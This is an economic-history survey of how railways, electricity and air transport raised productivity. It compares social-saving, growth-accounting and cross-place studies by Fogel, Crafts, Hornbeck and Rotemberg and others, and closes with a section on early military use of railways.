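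Other changes could also have made factories more productive. In *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), Devine points to the rise of large companies run by salaried managers, which the historian Alfred Chandler dated to the same period. He also describes how taking control of mines, shipping and railways let Henry Ford cut the time from ore to finished car from 14 days to 3.4 in the early 1920s. Even if Ford's assembly line counts as part of electrification, as David and Wright prefer, his control of his suppliers owed little to the electric motor.

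Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which factories used which layout, so David used the capacity of "secondary" motors as a proxy for unit drive. He found that it was strongly associated with productivity gains across industries in the 1920s. Ristuccia and Solomou define secondary motors as those running on current that a factory generated for itself. Such a motor could turn a long shaft as easily as a single lathe, so the association may show only that industries with more motors had larger productivity gains. Growth could also have led to the use of more motors, because industries that were already growing built new plants with the latest motors.

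The breadth of the surge does not identify its cause either. *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, which re-estimates American productivity from 1899 to 1941 with better measures of labour quality, finds that growth was broadly spread but slower than earlier estimates had suggested. It explicitly rejects the idea that growth spread like yeast from one dominant technology such as electricity, and finds the pattern consistent with many separate innovations. Thirteen industries can improve in the same decade for different reasons, particularly when investment is heavy and wages are rising.

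National time series cannot separate the effects of cheap power, expensive labour and new management, because all three reached American industry within a few years of one another. A better test would compare places that differed in their access to electricity but were otherwise alike. Fiszbein and co-authors made such a comparison, and they dispute that the payoff took so long.

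## National estimates of what each technology added to output

Economists have two main ways of estimating how much a technology added to a whole economy. Social saving estimates what it would have cost to do without the technology in a given year. Growth accounting divides a country's growth among its sources. Economic historians have mostly used social saving for railways and growth accounting for electricity and computers.

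### Social saving

The social saving of railways is the extra cost of moving the same goods by the best alternative if railways had not existed. A ton-mile is one ton moved one mile, so:

social saving = (cost per ton-mile by the alternative − cost per ton-mile by rail) × ton-miles carried by rail

In an invented country with a national income of $2 billion, railways carry 10 billion ton-miles of goods a year at 1 cent per ton-mile. If canals could carry the same goods for 1.5 cents, the social saving would be half a cent times 10 billion, which is $50 million, or 2.5 percent of national income. If the only alternative were wagons at 20 cents, the saving would be $1.9 billion, or 95 percent.

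The $1.9 billion gain over wagons is unrealistic, because most of those goods would never have been sent at wagon prices. If traffic instead halves whenever the price doubles, that gain falls to $300 million, while the gain over canals falls only from $50 million to about $41 million. The formula is therefore fairly reliable only when the alternative is nearly as cheap as rail. In a real case from *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010), the formula gives at least 4.5 times the true gain to passengers from having trains instead of stagecoaches in England and Wales in 1865.

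The economic historian Robert Fogel introduced the method in 1962 and developed it in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). He argued that the wide use of railways did not prove they had great value, since a railway only slightly cheaper than a canal could still take all the canal's traffic. He was answering historians who had called railways decisive in starting sustained American growth.

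Fogel estimated that in 1890 the social saving on farm goods travelling between regions was about 1 percent of national income. The saving within regions was harder to estimate, because without railways, farms far from water would have depended on wagons, and some crops would have cost more to cart away than they were worth. Rivers and existing or abandoned canals came within forty miles of 76 percent of farmland, according to a National Review article on Fogel's work. For the rest, Fogel asked which canals Americans would have dug without railways. He studied maps for routes and gradients and settled on 37 canals totalling 5,000 miles. He also allowed for better roads and left out shipments from land that farmers would have abandoned. These adjustments lowered the saving within regions to as little as 0.8 percent of gross national product (GNP).

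Without those adjustments, Fogel estimated the gain from all freight at no more than 4.7 percent of GNP. Spread over the sixty years from 1830, that is less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. His estimate excludes passengers, whose gain in 1890, including the time they saved, the economists Boyd and Walton later valued at 2.6 percent of GNP.

In a separate study published in 1965, Albert Fishlow estimated that the social saving from rail freight in 1859 was 3.7 percent of GNP. Railways were thus already worth a noticeable share of output less than thirty years after the first American lines opened. The main lines accounted for only 8 percent of his total because most of them ran where water transport was already good, while the more valuable lines replaced wagons.

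Fogel and Fishlow never agreed on how much railways saved the American economy in 1890. American railways carried about thirty times as much freight that year as in 1859, and Fishlow maintained that the saving had grown to at least 10 percent of output. Leunig concludes that nobody should treat any single figure as authoritative if two such careful researchers can differ by a factor of two.

Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*, collected estimates for freight in other countries. All of them assume that traffic would not have fallen if prices had been higher.

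| Country | Year | Social saving, % of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1859 | 3.7 |
| United States | 1890 | 4.7 |
| England and Wales | 1865 | 4.1 |
| England and Wales | 1890 | 10.2 |
| Russia | 1907 | 4.6 |
| India | 1900 | 9.0 |
| Brazil | 1913 | 18.0 |
| Argentina | 1913 | 26.0 |
| Mexico | 1910 | 31.5 |

The largest gains from railways went to Latin American countries that imported the technology decades after Britain developed it. Mexico and Brazil had few canals, so their railways mostly replaced wagons and mules. Britain already had canals and coastal ships, and in 1910 ships still carried almost 60 percent of its domestic freight, measured in ton-miles.

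The ranking is rough because researchers studied different years, and the estimate for Spain in 1912 later fell from 18.5 percent to 7.0 percent. Leunig also points to China, where the figure for 1933 is only 0.5 percent. China may have built too few lines to gain much, or its river transport may have been good enough already.

In Britain, the companies that built the railways kept only part of the benefit. Crafts reports that railway investment earned about 15 percent a year for society as a whole but about 5 percent for investors, largely because rival lines and coastal ships held prices down.

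### The dispute between David and Fogel

In a 1969 critique of Fogel, Paul David objected mainly that social saving leaves out economies of scale. Cheaper transport lets a factory sell to more distant customers. If its cost per item falls as it makes more, those customers gain from cheaper goods as well as cheaper transport, but social saving includes only the gain from transport. David thought the full benefit might be ten times the social saving.

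He named no industries where this had happened, which weakens such a large claim. Leunig gives the example of Sears, the mail-order company, whose 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages. Sears could buy and sell on that scale only because trains delivered quickly and reliably nationwide, and canals would have been a poor substitute.

A saving calculated for one year's traffic also leaves out later gains from new investment. If a manufacturer builds a larger factory because transport is cheap, output rises in later years too.

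Answering his critics in 1979, Fogel conceded that he should have estimated how far traffic depended on price. Allowing for this helped his case because it made railways look less important. If traffic halves when the price doubles, his estimate for farm goods falls by 28 percent and Fishlow's estimate for freight by 48 percent. Crafts assumes that traffic responds half as strongly and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the published estimates are about double what they should be. But his formula halves an estimate only where the alternative costs about nine times as much as rail, and lowers it by just 17 percent where the alternative costs twice as much.

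Fogel did not accept that leaving out economies of scale was a serious omission. Crafts thinks it may be more serious than Fogel allowed, and cites a simulation in which the total benefit of better transport is up to 50 percent greater than the benefit to its users. That would raise Fogel's estimate from 4.7 percent of GNP to at most about 7 percent, whereas David's factor of ten would raise it to 47 percent. For Britain in 1911, however, Crafts and Abay Mulatu found only a small gain from firms moving closer together, because canals had already made that possible.

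Fogel's figure also depends on what water transport would have cost without railways. He assumed that canal and river carriers would have competed just as hard with one another. The economist Thomas Holmes disputes this, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *railroad redux*. If Holmes is right, shippers would have paid more than Fogel supposed.

Fogel mainly wanted to show that the American economy could have managed without railways, so he reasonably chose assumptions that exaggerated their value. But those assumptions exaggerate only the gain to people who sent goods by rail. If economies of scale were common, the 4.7 percent estimate is not an upper limit on the gain to the whole economy.

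### Growth accounting

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added each year to the growth of British output per worker. His formula adds the effect of having more of the new equipment to the effect of producing its services more efficiently:

contribution = (share of national income earned by the technology's capital × growth of that capital per worker) + (producing industry's output as a share of GDP × growth of its total factor productivity)

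Railways added 0.26 percentage points a year to growth in British output per worker between 1850 and 1870. Of this, 0.12 points came from railway capital per worker, which grew by 5.9 percent a year and is multiplied by railway profits' average share of GDP, 2.1 percent. The other 0.14 points came from the industry's productivity, which grew by 3.5 percent a year and is multiplied by the average ratio of railway output to GDP, 4.0 percent.

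*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) earlier used much the same method for electricity and computers in the United States. Its figures are slightly higher because they count all growth in the technology's capital instead of growth in that capital per worker.

For Britain, the contributions in percentage points a year were:

| Period | Railways | All steam, including railways |
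|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

For the United States, they were:

| Technology | Period | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–29 (part of the above) | 0.98 |
| Computers, software and communications equipment | 1974–90 | 0.69 |
| | 1991–95 | 0.79 |
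| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

Railways made their largest contribution 20 to 40 years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened. Steam as a whole took much longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in 1830 British industry still got as much power from water as from steam. Watt's engines burned too much coal to replace waterwheels in most places, and high-pressure engines became practical for textile mills only in the 1840s. Crafts estimates that steam had its main effect about 80 years after Watt's engine, and electricity about 40 years after the first commercial power stations.

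Railways thus raised output sooner than the two technologies with wider uses. This is only weak evidence that having wider uses delays a technology's effect on output, because railway builders could draw on sixty years of experience with Watt's engine.

The early railway figures depend on how one treats investment. In 1830–50, 0.14 of the 0.16 points a year came from the amount of capital that investors put into track and trains. Fogel would have left this out because the investors could have earned a normal return elsewhere. By his reasoning, railways added only 0.02 points a year in their first two decades. Growth accounting gives the higher figure because it includes what the investment contributed without subtracting what the same money would have produced elsewhere.

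Much of the delay also came from new industries' small share of GDP. Railway output averaged only 1 percent of GDP between 1830 and 1850. An industry of that size would have to raise its productivity by 50 percent every year to add half a percentage point to national growth.

By these estimates, computers had a larger effect than steam even before 1995. Part of the gap exists because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, and nobody has done the same for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds nearly 0.2 percentage points a year to the figures for computers. Without the adjustment, computers' contribution before 1995 would be close to electricity's in 1899–1929.

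### Electricity's part in the 1920s

Most of the 0.98 points for electricity in the 1920s comes from a single estimate. David and Wright compared manufacturing industries and attributed 2.4 points of their yearly productivity growth to unit drive. Crafts multiplied this by manufacturing's share of the economy, roughly 30 percent, to get 0.7 points. He treated it as a spillover, a productivity gain beyond the normal return on factories' motors. Without the spillover, electricity contributed about 0.3 points.

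Crafts later helped to produce a much lower estimate in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017). This working paper, published as an article in 2019, revised the *Vision* paper that had rejected electricity as the dominant cause of the surge. It compared more manufacturing industries than David had and estimated the spillover for the 1920s at 0.16 percentage points a year. Power companies and makers of electrical machinery add 0.07 points, for a total of 0.23. Total factor productivity in the private economy grew by 1.63 percent a year, so electricity accounts for about 14 percent of that growth.

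The 0.98 and the 0.23 are not directly comparable, because the larger figure includes investment in electrical equipment. Without that investment it would be 0.75, still more than three times the later estimate. The later study has better data, but it also infers spillovers from whether productivity growth sped up more in industries that added more motors per hour worked. Such a pattern could have other causes, and Bakker and colleagues advise caution. For the 1930s, they found no clear spillover from electric motors.

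Their figures also show that an old technology can keep adding to growth for decades. From 1899 to 1941, productivity gains on American railways added 0.12 percentage points a year to national growth. Gains at power companies and electrical manufacturers together added 0.09 points, excluding spillovers. Railways were nearly seventy years old in 1899, but they were a large industry and still improving.

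### Air transport

Airlines before 1941 were too small to matter in national accounts. Bakker and colleagues give no separate figure for airlines, which presumably belong to their "residual transport" group, along with lorries, ships and pipelines. That group produced 1.8 percent of private output in 1929–41 and added about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Much of that probably came from lorries, whose share of freight between cities almost tripled in the 1930s.

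American airlines took in less than $100 million in 1940, when national output was about $100 billion. Their share was about 0.1 percent, so even productivity growth of 20 percent a year would have added only 0.02 percentage points to national growth. The transport equipment industry, which includes aircraft manufacture, contributed 0.14 points a year in the 1920s, but it mostly made cars.

Leunig roughly estimated the social saving from one type of jet airliner, the Boeing 737. He compared its cost per seat-mile with that of the first generation of jets, the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8, and put the saving at around $30 billion a year, or 0.2 percent of GDP. This is the gain from a better jet over an older one, so it is little guide to the value of flying itself. The percentage implies a GDP of about $15 trillion, roughly that of the United States when he wrote. If his mileage includes 737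 flights worldwide, the saving is a smaller share of the combined output of the countries that benefited.

A fuller estimate would have to include the value of speed. Social saving treats a new technology as a cheaper way of doing the same thing, but no ship could cross the Atlantic in a few hours, as an aircraft can. Crafts notes the same problem with early railway passengers, who often paid more than the coach fare because the train was faster. Researchers can estimate the value of the hours saved, but journeys that nobody would have made before are harder to value.

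### Gains that appear in other industries

Neither method deals well with benefits that show up in industries other than the one that supplied the technology. When Sears used railways to sell more cheaply, the accounts recorded a gain in retailing. Leunig calculates that by 1916 Ford's assembly line was saving buyers of the Model T about 1 percent of GDP a year, though he assumes they would have bought just as many cars at the old price. Growth accounting credits this gain to car making, even if the assembly line should count as part of electrification, as David and Wright argue.

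Reassigning such gains can greatly change how much growth is attributed to each technology, but it leaves total national productivity growth the same. In Bakker and colleagues' figures, wholesale and retail trade contributed more to American productivity growth between 1899 and 1941 than any other industry, at 0.22 of the 1.29 percentage points a year. Shops benefited from lorries, telephones and electric light, but also from growing larger. The era's great inventions, a group that includes electricity, the combustion engine and modern chemistry, account for 38 percent of productivity growth if all of the gain in trade is attributed to them, and 21 percent if none of it is.

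Both methods also start from the technology's own industry, so they can miss gains from moving work and materials to places that use them better. *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing*, by Hornbeck and Rotemberg, compares counties by market access, or how cheaply each could trade with all the others. It estimates that American productivity would have been 25 percent lower without railways.

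## Comparisons of places and factories that got the technology with those that did not

Comparing places that had a railway or a power line with places that did not can overstate what the technology was worth. Railway companies built towards towns that they expected to grow, and the factory owners who bought electric motors early may have been better managers, so those towns and factories would probably have done well anyway. Researchers therefore look for differences in access that had little to do with a place's prospects, such as those caused by track laid hundreds of miles away, a river that happened to suit a power station, or a rule about how long an airline crew could work.

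Most of these studies also compare changes instead of levels. If output per worker rises by 30 percent in towns that get cheap electricity and by 20 percent in towns that do not, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points, even if the electrified towns were richer to start with. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have grown equally fast without the cheap electricity, which nobody can observe. Researchers can check whether the two groups grew at the same rate beforehand, but something else may have changed just when the electricity arrived.

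### Railways and market access

By 1890 railways had affected nearly every American county, whether or not it had track of its own, so no untouched group remained for comparison. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, an article with the same title as Fogel's book, dealt with this by calculating each county's market access. In this measure, trading partners with more people count for more:

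market access of county o = sum, over every other county d, of (population of d) × (trade cost between o and d)^(−θ)

The trade cost is 1 plus the freight charge as a share of the goods' value, and θ sets how steeply trade falls as that cost rises. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, estimate that θ is about 3.05 and that a ton of goods was worth $38.70 on average. They use freight rates of 0.63 cents per ton-mile by rail, 0.49 cents by water and 23.1 cents by wagon, plus 50 cents a ton for each transfer to or from a train or boat.

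With these values, a city of 100,000 people 300 miles away adds about 4,400 to a county's market access if goods must go by wagon, because freight would cost more than the goods are worth. If they can go all the way by train, the city adds about 80,000. If farmers must first cart their goods 20 miles to the station, it adds 58,000, because carting them that far costs more than the train journey.

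A county's market access changes when somebody builds a railway line in another state. Researchers can therefore exclude the track that a company laid in a county because the county looked promising, and measure the effects of more distant track instead. Counties on navigable water gained less from railways because they could already trade cheaply.

Donaldson and Hornbeck compared changes in market access with changes in the value of farmland between 1870 and 1890. They chose land because, unlike workers and money, it can't move to wherever it would earn most, so the benefits of better transport should raise its price. They estimate that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the total value of American farmland by 60 percent, and that more canals or better country roads would have made up little of the loss.

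The 60 percent loss is in the value of land, which reflects many years of future income. It is equivalent to an annual loss of 3.2 percent of GNP, close to the 2.7 percent Fogel estimated from farm goods using a very different method. Both estimates assume that the rest of the economy was working efficiently.

### Why input distortions enlarge the estimate

Hornbeck and Rotemberg dropped that assumption. They studied manufacturing in 1,802 counties from 1860 to 1880 and found that county productivity rose by an extra 20 percent where market access grew by an extra 24 percent. They used an unusual definition of county productivity, the value of what a county's factories sold minus what they paid for materials, labour and capital. Total factor productivity hardly changed. Sales rose by 19 percent and spending on materials and labour by about as much, so the factories were producing more in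 much the same way as before.

The result held when they controlled for railway building in and around each county. Distant track is still an imperfect basis for comparison, because companies planned trunk lines for whole regions, and a region that investors expected to boom could gain from track laid far outside it. Hornbeck and Rotemberg reduced this problem by comparing counties within the same state.

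To estimate the national effect, they modelled trade between 2,722 counties and then removed the railways from the model. They estimate that the loss in 1890 would have been worth 26.7 percent of GDP, about ten times Fogel's figure.

The difference comes from how much the country loses when a factory shrinks. Fogel's method assumes that the last $100 a factory spends on labour and materials adds $100 of output. If more expensive transport makes the factory cut back, those inputs can produce $100 of output elsewhere, and the country loses only the extra freight cost. But in the census returns, manufacturers spent only about 80 cents on inputs for every dollar of sales. If doubling the inputs would have doubled the output, as Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume, spending another 80 cents would have added another dollar of sales.

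Factories may have passed up this gain because they could not borrow, or because they held output down to keep prices high. Such obstacles, which economists call input distortions, keep firms from using as much labour, material or capital as would be worthwhile for the economy. Railways gave factories a reason to expand even though the distortions remained, and each expansion was worth more than it cost. A calculation of freight savings leaves out this gain, so it no longer sets an upper limit on the value of railways.

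Most of the 26.7 percent loss is the product of three numbers. The average gap between the value of extra output and its cost was about 13 percent of sales. Total sales were 1.6 times GDP, because firms sell to one another. In the model, removing the railways reduces inputs by about two-thirds, or 1.11 in natural logarithms. The product, 0.132 × 1.6 × 1.11, is 0.23, which corresponds to a loss of about 21 percent. The other 6 percentage points come from labour and materials that would have left counties where the gap was especially wide.

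The fall of two-thirds in inputs depends on an assumption about immigration. Hornbeck and Rotemberg tried several:

| Fall in US population without railways | Fall in real wages | Productivity loss, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 5.5 |
| 33% | 22% | 14 |
| 51% | 13% | 20 |
| 66% | None | 26.7 |

The bottom row assumes that, without railways, people would have stayed away from the United States or left until wages there were as high as they had been with railways. The top row assumes that everyone would have come anyway, crowded into places near water and paid more for goods. Hornbeck and Rotemberg think the true figure is between the two. Even in the top row, the 5.5 percent is added to Fogel's 2.7 percent for higher transport costs, so the total is three times his estimate.

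The larger figures also depend on the distortions being real and widespread. Hornbeck and Rotemberg had no detailed cost data for farms, so they assumed that farms faced the same distortions as factories in their county. If only manufacturing had distortions, the estimated loss falls from 26.7 to 16.5 percent. They also estimated the cost of capital from mortgage interest rates. If some of the missing 20 cents compensated owners for risk or covered costs that the census did not record, the true gap was smaller. Their 99 percent confidence interval, from 24.7 to 26.9 percent, does not account for these uncertainties. "A quarter of GDP" is therefore better read as the high end of a wide range.

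In the model, productivity in 1890 would have been 26.7 percent lower with no railways and 15.6 percent lower with only those of 1860. The 1860 network thus supplied about two-fifths of the benefit with less than a fifth of the 1890 track. Fogel's proposed canals would have recovered only 12 percent of the loss from having no railways, whereas railways that charged twice as much would have kept two-thirds of the benefit.

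Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that railway capital returned 48 percent a year to society, and that the railway companies kept 7 percent of that return. These figures again use the bottom row of the table. Crafts estimated a social return of about 15 percent for Britain, but his method leaves out gains from distortions, so the two estimates do not show that American railways were three times as worthwhile.

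### Cheap electricity near waterfalls

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020; working paper, revised 2024) studies electricity using census records of 142 industries in 134 urban areas from 1890 to 1940. Early hydroelectric stations produced much cheaper electricity than steam stations, but sending it far was too expensive, so the paper compares counties within 70 km of a large hydroelectric station on a 1912 map with counties further away. It uses 70 km because the benefit in prices and electricity use seemed to fade beyond that distance.

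Rivers have other advantages, such as cheap transport, so the study also compares industries. Some, such as flour milling and ice making, already used a lot of power in 1890, while others used little. Cheap transport should help both groups, but cheap electricity should help the heavy users more. The estimate is how much further the heavy users pulled ahead of the light users near hydropower than elsewhere.

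By 1900, an industry three-quarters of the way up the ranking by power use had pulled ahead of one a quarter of the way up by an extra 4 percent in output per worker. By 1920 the gap was 10 to 11 percent, and it stayed there until 1940. Part of the gap could reflect power stations being built where heavy industry was about to grow. However, their main customers at first were often street lighting and trams, and there was no clear sign of such an advantage in 1880.

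Within about ten years of getting electricity, factories also used more capital per worker, employed relatively fewer craftsmen and more low-skilled production workers, and divided work among more occupations. Employment grew along with productivity where firms were small, but not where they were large. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that reorganisation was less of an obstacle than David had thought.

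They explain the apparent conflict with his work by running the comparison with and without accounting for location. When they compared power-intensive industries with others across the whole country, they found no significant gain until 1930. When they also compared counties near hydropower with the rest, the gain appeared 20 to 30 years earlier. Factories with cheap electricity benefited quickly, but too few had it to raise the national average for their industry.

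A cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, shows how quickly a factory could adapt to electricity. The riverbank was too steep for ordinary water power, so the mill began running on hydroelectricity in 1894. Its motors were designed for the mill and were reportedly at least six times as powerful as anything General Electric had built before. Inventors also took up electricity before it was widely used. By 1895, about a tenth of American manufacturing patents mentioned it in some form.

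The evidence for a gain by 1920 is stronger than the evidence for a gain by 1900. Electric motors were still rare in factories in 1899, so a 4 percent effect a year later is surprisingly large. Some of the stations on the 1912 map may not have existed in 1900. When the researchers used only 44 stations listed in the 1900 census, they still found gains by 1920, but the estimates were much noisier.

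The effect also looks too large. The 1920 figures imply that 1 percent more electric horsepower, relative to value added, raised output per worker by 1.5 percent. That cannot hold in general, because electric horsepower per worker rose about a hundredfold between 1890 and 1910 and output per worker did not rise nearly as much. Either the figures understate how much more electricity these industries used near hydropower, or being near hydropower brought them some other benefit.

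The comparison also does not explain the productivity surge of the 1920s. The gap between counties near hydropower and those far from it stopped widening around 1920, so whatever sped up growth in that decade helped both about equally. Part of the reason may be that large steam turbines had by then made electricity cheap in many more places.

### Cotton mills in North Carolina

County averages cannot show whether the factories that gained were the ones that had electrified. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used state reports that name individual factories and list their sources of power. He followed 714 North Carolina cotton mills, with 5,426 yearly records in all. In 1905, 5 percent of them used electricity and 82 percent used steam. By 1926, 83 percent used electricity and 17 percent still used steam. (Some mills used both.)

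Damron compared changes at mills that electrified with changes at mills that did not. This removes the effect of lasting differences between mills, such as a good site, but would still overstate the value of electricity if a new manager bought motors and improved everything else too. Mills that electrified raised output and productivity. Extra capital and energy explain relatively little of the rise in output per worker, and the mills neither switched to better products nor added night shifts. Better layout and steadier running remain plausible causes, but the reports do not describe what happened inside the buildings.

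Wages also rose on average, and rose most for the best-paid workers. Damron sees this as a sign that electricity made skill more valuable, but Fiszbein and colleagues found that factories hired relatively more low-skilled workers. Both could be right if electrified factories needed fewer skilled people but depended on them more.

Many mills waited a long time to electrify despite these gains. Damron found that mills running on water power were less likely to electrify than those running on steam. He attributes this to money already sunk in dams and waterwheels, which supports David's account of why owners kept old equipment. Water power was also cheap to run, so these owners may have had less to save by switching.

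Corporations electrified more often than partnerships and single owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. But corporations may also have differed in other ways, such as size, so type of ownership is an imperfect measure of access to finance.

Being near a hydropower plant made a mill more likely to electrify, but only within 30 km. From 1905 the Southern Power Company invested in cotton mills to win customers for its electricity. Some mills may therefore have electrified because of this investment, and not only because they were close to the company's power lines.

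### Air routes and the spread of knowledge

Commercial aviation allows a clean comparison between pairs of cities just under and just over 6,000 miles apart. For decades, American rules required extra pilots and sleeping quarters on flights of more than 12 hours, and other countries had similar limits. A 12-hour flight covers about 6,000 miles, so a route slightly longer than that cost much more to run than one slightly shorter. Shanghai is 5,650 miles from Milan and 6,350 from Madrid. Direct flights from Shanghai to Milan began in 2003, but there were none to Madrid until 2016.

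*Long-Range Growth* (Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2018) tests whether air links make places grow. It relies on the fact that whether a city has many potential partners for direct flights at 5,900 miles or at 6,100 is largely an accident of geography. Places near airports with more potential partners just under 6,000 miles away gained more direct flights and grew faster, as measured by satellite readings of light at night. In an earlier version covering 819 cities, Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott (2016) estimated that new connections explain about 6 percent of the growth in night light between 1992 and 2010 for the median place.

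Investment followed the passenger flights. Companies in Shanghai and Milan had more than three times as many ownership links with each other as companies in Shanghai and Madrid did. About three-quarters of the additional links in the study were between owners in rich countries and firms in middle-income ones. Poor cities gained little. Vientiane, the capital of Laos, had many potential partners at the right distance, but it was too poor for airlines to add the flights.

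Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott found no sign that places further from an airport shrank as places near it grew, so the airport was not simply drawing business from its surroundings. Business could still have shifted between distant cities, for example if a company opened an office in Shanghai instead of Jakarta because of the flights.

These gains came about ninety years after the Wright brothers' first flight, so they do not show how soon aviation brought economic benefits. Pauly and Stipanicic (2021), in *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge*, studied an earlier change, the arrival of jet airliners. Between 1951 and 1966, the journey time from New York to San Francisco fell from 11 hours to 5 hours 35 minutes, and travel times between American airports more than 2,000 km apart fell by 41 percent on average. Faster aircraft accounted for about 90 percent of the time saved. A federal regulator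 controlled fares and routes, so airlines had little freedom to favour the cities with the best prospects.

Pauly and Stipanicic used citations between company patents to trace the spread of knowledge. Over distances of more than 2,000 km, faster air travel raised citations by 6.9 percent, about a third of the actual increase. The latest version of their paper, *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge*, puts the share at 30 percent. Planes carried few goods in those years, so citations probably rose because inventors and managers could meet more easily.

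They also estimate that better access to distant knowledge accounts for almost 80 percent of the growth in new patents. That is hard to believe, because the US government was spending heavily on space-race research at the time. Patenting grew 2.1 percentage points a year faster in the South and West than in the Northeast and Midwest, and their more modest estimate is that shorter journeys explain about 35 percent of that difference.

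Jet airliners entered service in 1952, so this benefit arrived in less than fifteen years. Airlines could replace propeller aircraft with jets on routes that already had airports and customers, whereas the first airlines had to build up both.

### Fast local gains and slow national ones

These comparisons change the explanation for electricity's long delay more than the estimate of its length. Some factories gained well before 1920, which fits the reports Crocker collected in 1901, but for American manufacturing as a whole the gains still came in the 1920s. David had also named expensive electricity as a cause, so the dispute is mainly about how much of the delay came from price and how much from the difficulty of changing factories.

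Whether a country could have shortened the wait depends on what the main obstacle was. If it was supply, as Fiszbein and colleagues argue, building power stations and transmission lines earlier would have brought the national gain sooner. If it was old buildings and equipment, cheap power would have helped much less until owners were ready to replace them. The North Carolina mills had both problems, and some of their owners probably could not raise the money to electrify.

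Comparing places can also overstate or understate the gain to the whole country. Suppose two towns each produce $100 million of goods a year. One gets cheap electricity and its output rises by $10 million, but $6 million of that comes from customers it took from the other town. The gap between the towns is then $16 million, while the country has gained only $4 million. If the first town instead takes no customers and sells better machines that help the second town gain $8 million, the gap is only $2 million, while the country has gained $18 million.

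The 10 percent that Fiszbein and colleagues found is a gap of this sort, between industries as well as counties, so it cannot replace a national estimate of what electricity added. Hornbeck and Rotemberg needed a model to turn their county results into a national figure. They got both 5.5 percent and 26.7 percent from the same county comparisons by changing only their assumption about how many people would have lived in the United States without railways.

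## Railways in war, from the first troop trains to 1918

Railways gave armies the same cheap, fast overland transport that they gave farmers and factories. Gabel (1997), in *Railroad Generalship*, compares a train of the 1860s with the wagons it replaced. Six mules could pull 1.5 tons of supplies about 333 miles on a ton of fodder, or 500 ton-miles. A locomotive went only 35 miles on a ton of fuel, but it could pull 150 tons, or 5,250 ton-miles. The train was also about five times as fast, so an army needed fewer vehicles to keep up the same flow of supplies.

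Before the fighting started, trains could gather an army at the frontier from all over the country while the enemy was still marching. During a campaign they could bring food, ammunition and replacements as far as the railhead, the last station they could safely reach. Beyond it, everything went by wagon. In early 1863 the Union army in Virginia received about 800 tons of supplies a day at its railhead at Falmouth. Gabel estimates that hauling them any further would have taken 400 to 800 wagons a day, so field armies tended to stay close to their railheads.

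Rail transport also tied an army's plans to a timetable. Hundreds of trains had to share a few tracks, so staff officers needed to decide in advance which battalion would travel on which train. Prussia's war minister in 1841, Hermann von Boyen, already feared that this would make the country's war plans rigid, according to Kelley (2022) in *Prussian Absorption of U.S. Lessons in the Military Uses of Railroads*.

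### The first troop trains

Soon after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, it carried a British regiment 34 miles in two hours, a journey that would have taken two days on foot (Pratt, 1915, *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest, 1833-1914*). Large forces with horses and guns were much harder to move by rail. An army corps would need 20 days by rail to cover a distance it could march in 16, according to calculations in a German pamphlet of 1836.

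Prussia sent 12,000 men to Cracow by rail in 1846, and three years later Russia sent 30,000 from Poland to join the Austrian army. When Prussia and Austria came close to war in 1850, Austria moved 75,000 men to the Silesian frontier. The journey of about 150 miles took 26 days because the lines were single-track and the railways were short of staff and wagons. Pratt says the troops could have marched there in the same time. Kelley describes the Austrian movement as smooth and the Prussian one as a mess, with battalions separated from their equipment and supplies piling up at stations. The Austrian movement may have gone badly but still better than the Prussian one.

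Results soon improved. These figures are Pratt's, except that the ranges for 1863 also take in Gabel's:

| Year | Army | Men | Journey | Days by rail | Estimated days on foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | Austria | 75,000 | Vienna and Hungary to the Silesian frontier | 26 | 26 |
| 1851 | Austria | 14,500 | Cracow to Hradish | 2 | 15 |
| 1859 | France | 76,000 | Paris to the Mediterranean or the Sardinian frontier | 10 | 60 |
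| 1859 | Austria | 40,000 | Prague to Verona | 14 | 64 |
| 1863 | United States | 23,000–25,000 | Virginia to Tennessee | 7–12 | 90 |

The two movements of 1859 were part of the war that France and Sardinia fought against Austria in northern Italy. Railways took troops to the war and sometimes almost into battle. At Montebello, the Austrians watched train after train bring reinforcements to the troops they were attacking.

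The French had not organised their supplies nearly as well. The day after they defeated the Austrians at Solferino, they had only biscuits too mouldy to eat, and they could not pursue the retreating army. French troop trains travelled about one and a half times as fast as Austrian ones, but both armies reached Italy by rail in a few weeks, so it would be hard to argue that railways decided the war.

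### The American Civil War

Railways mattered more in the American Civil War of 1861–65 because distances were greater and roads were worse. Pratt doubts that the two sides could have fought the war without them. In the first major battle, at Bull Run in July 1861, Confederate troops arrived by train in time to help defeat a Union army.

In September 1863 both sides sent troops by rail to the same front. About 12,000 Confederates travelled 800 miles from Virginia to northern Georgia and helped to win the Battle of Chickamauga. The Union then sent two corps 1,200 miles to reinforce the defeated army. Pratt says that 23,000 men made the journey in seven days, whereas Gabel gives 25,000 men and about twelve days. Gabel's figures are probably more reliable, since Pratt drew on a magazine memoir. By either account, the Union moved more men farther in no more time than the Confederates took.

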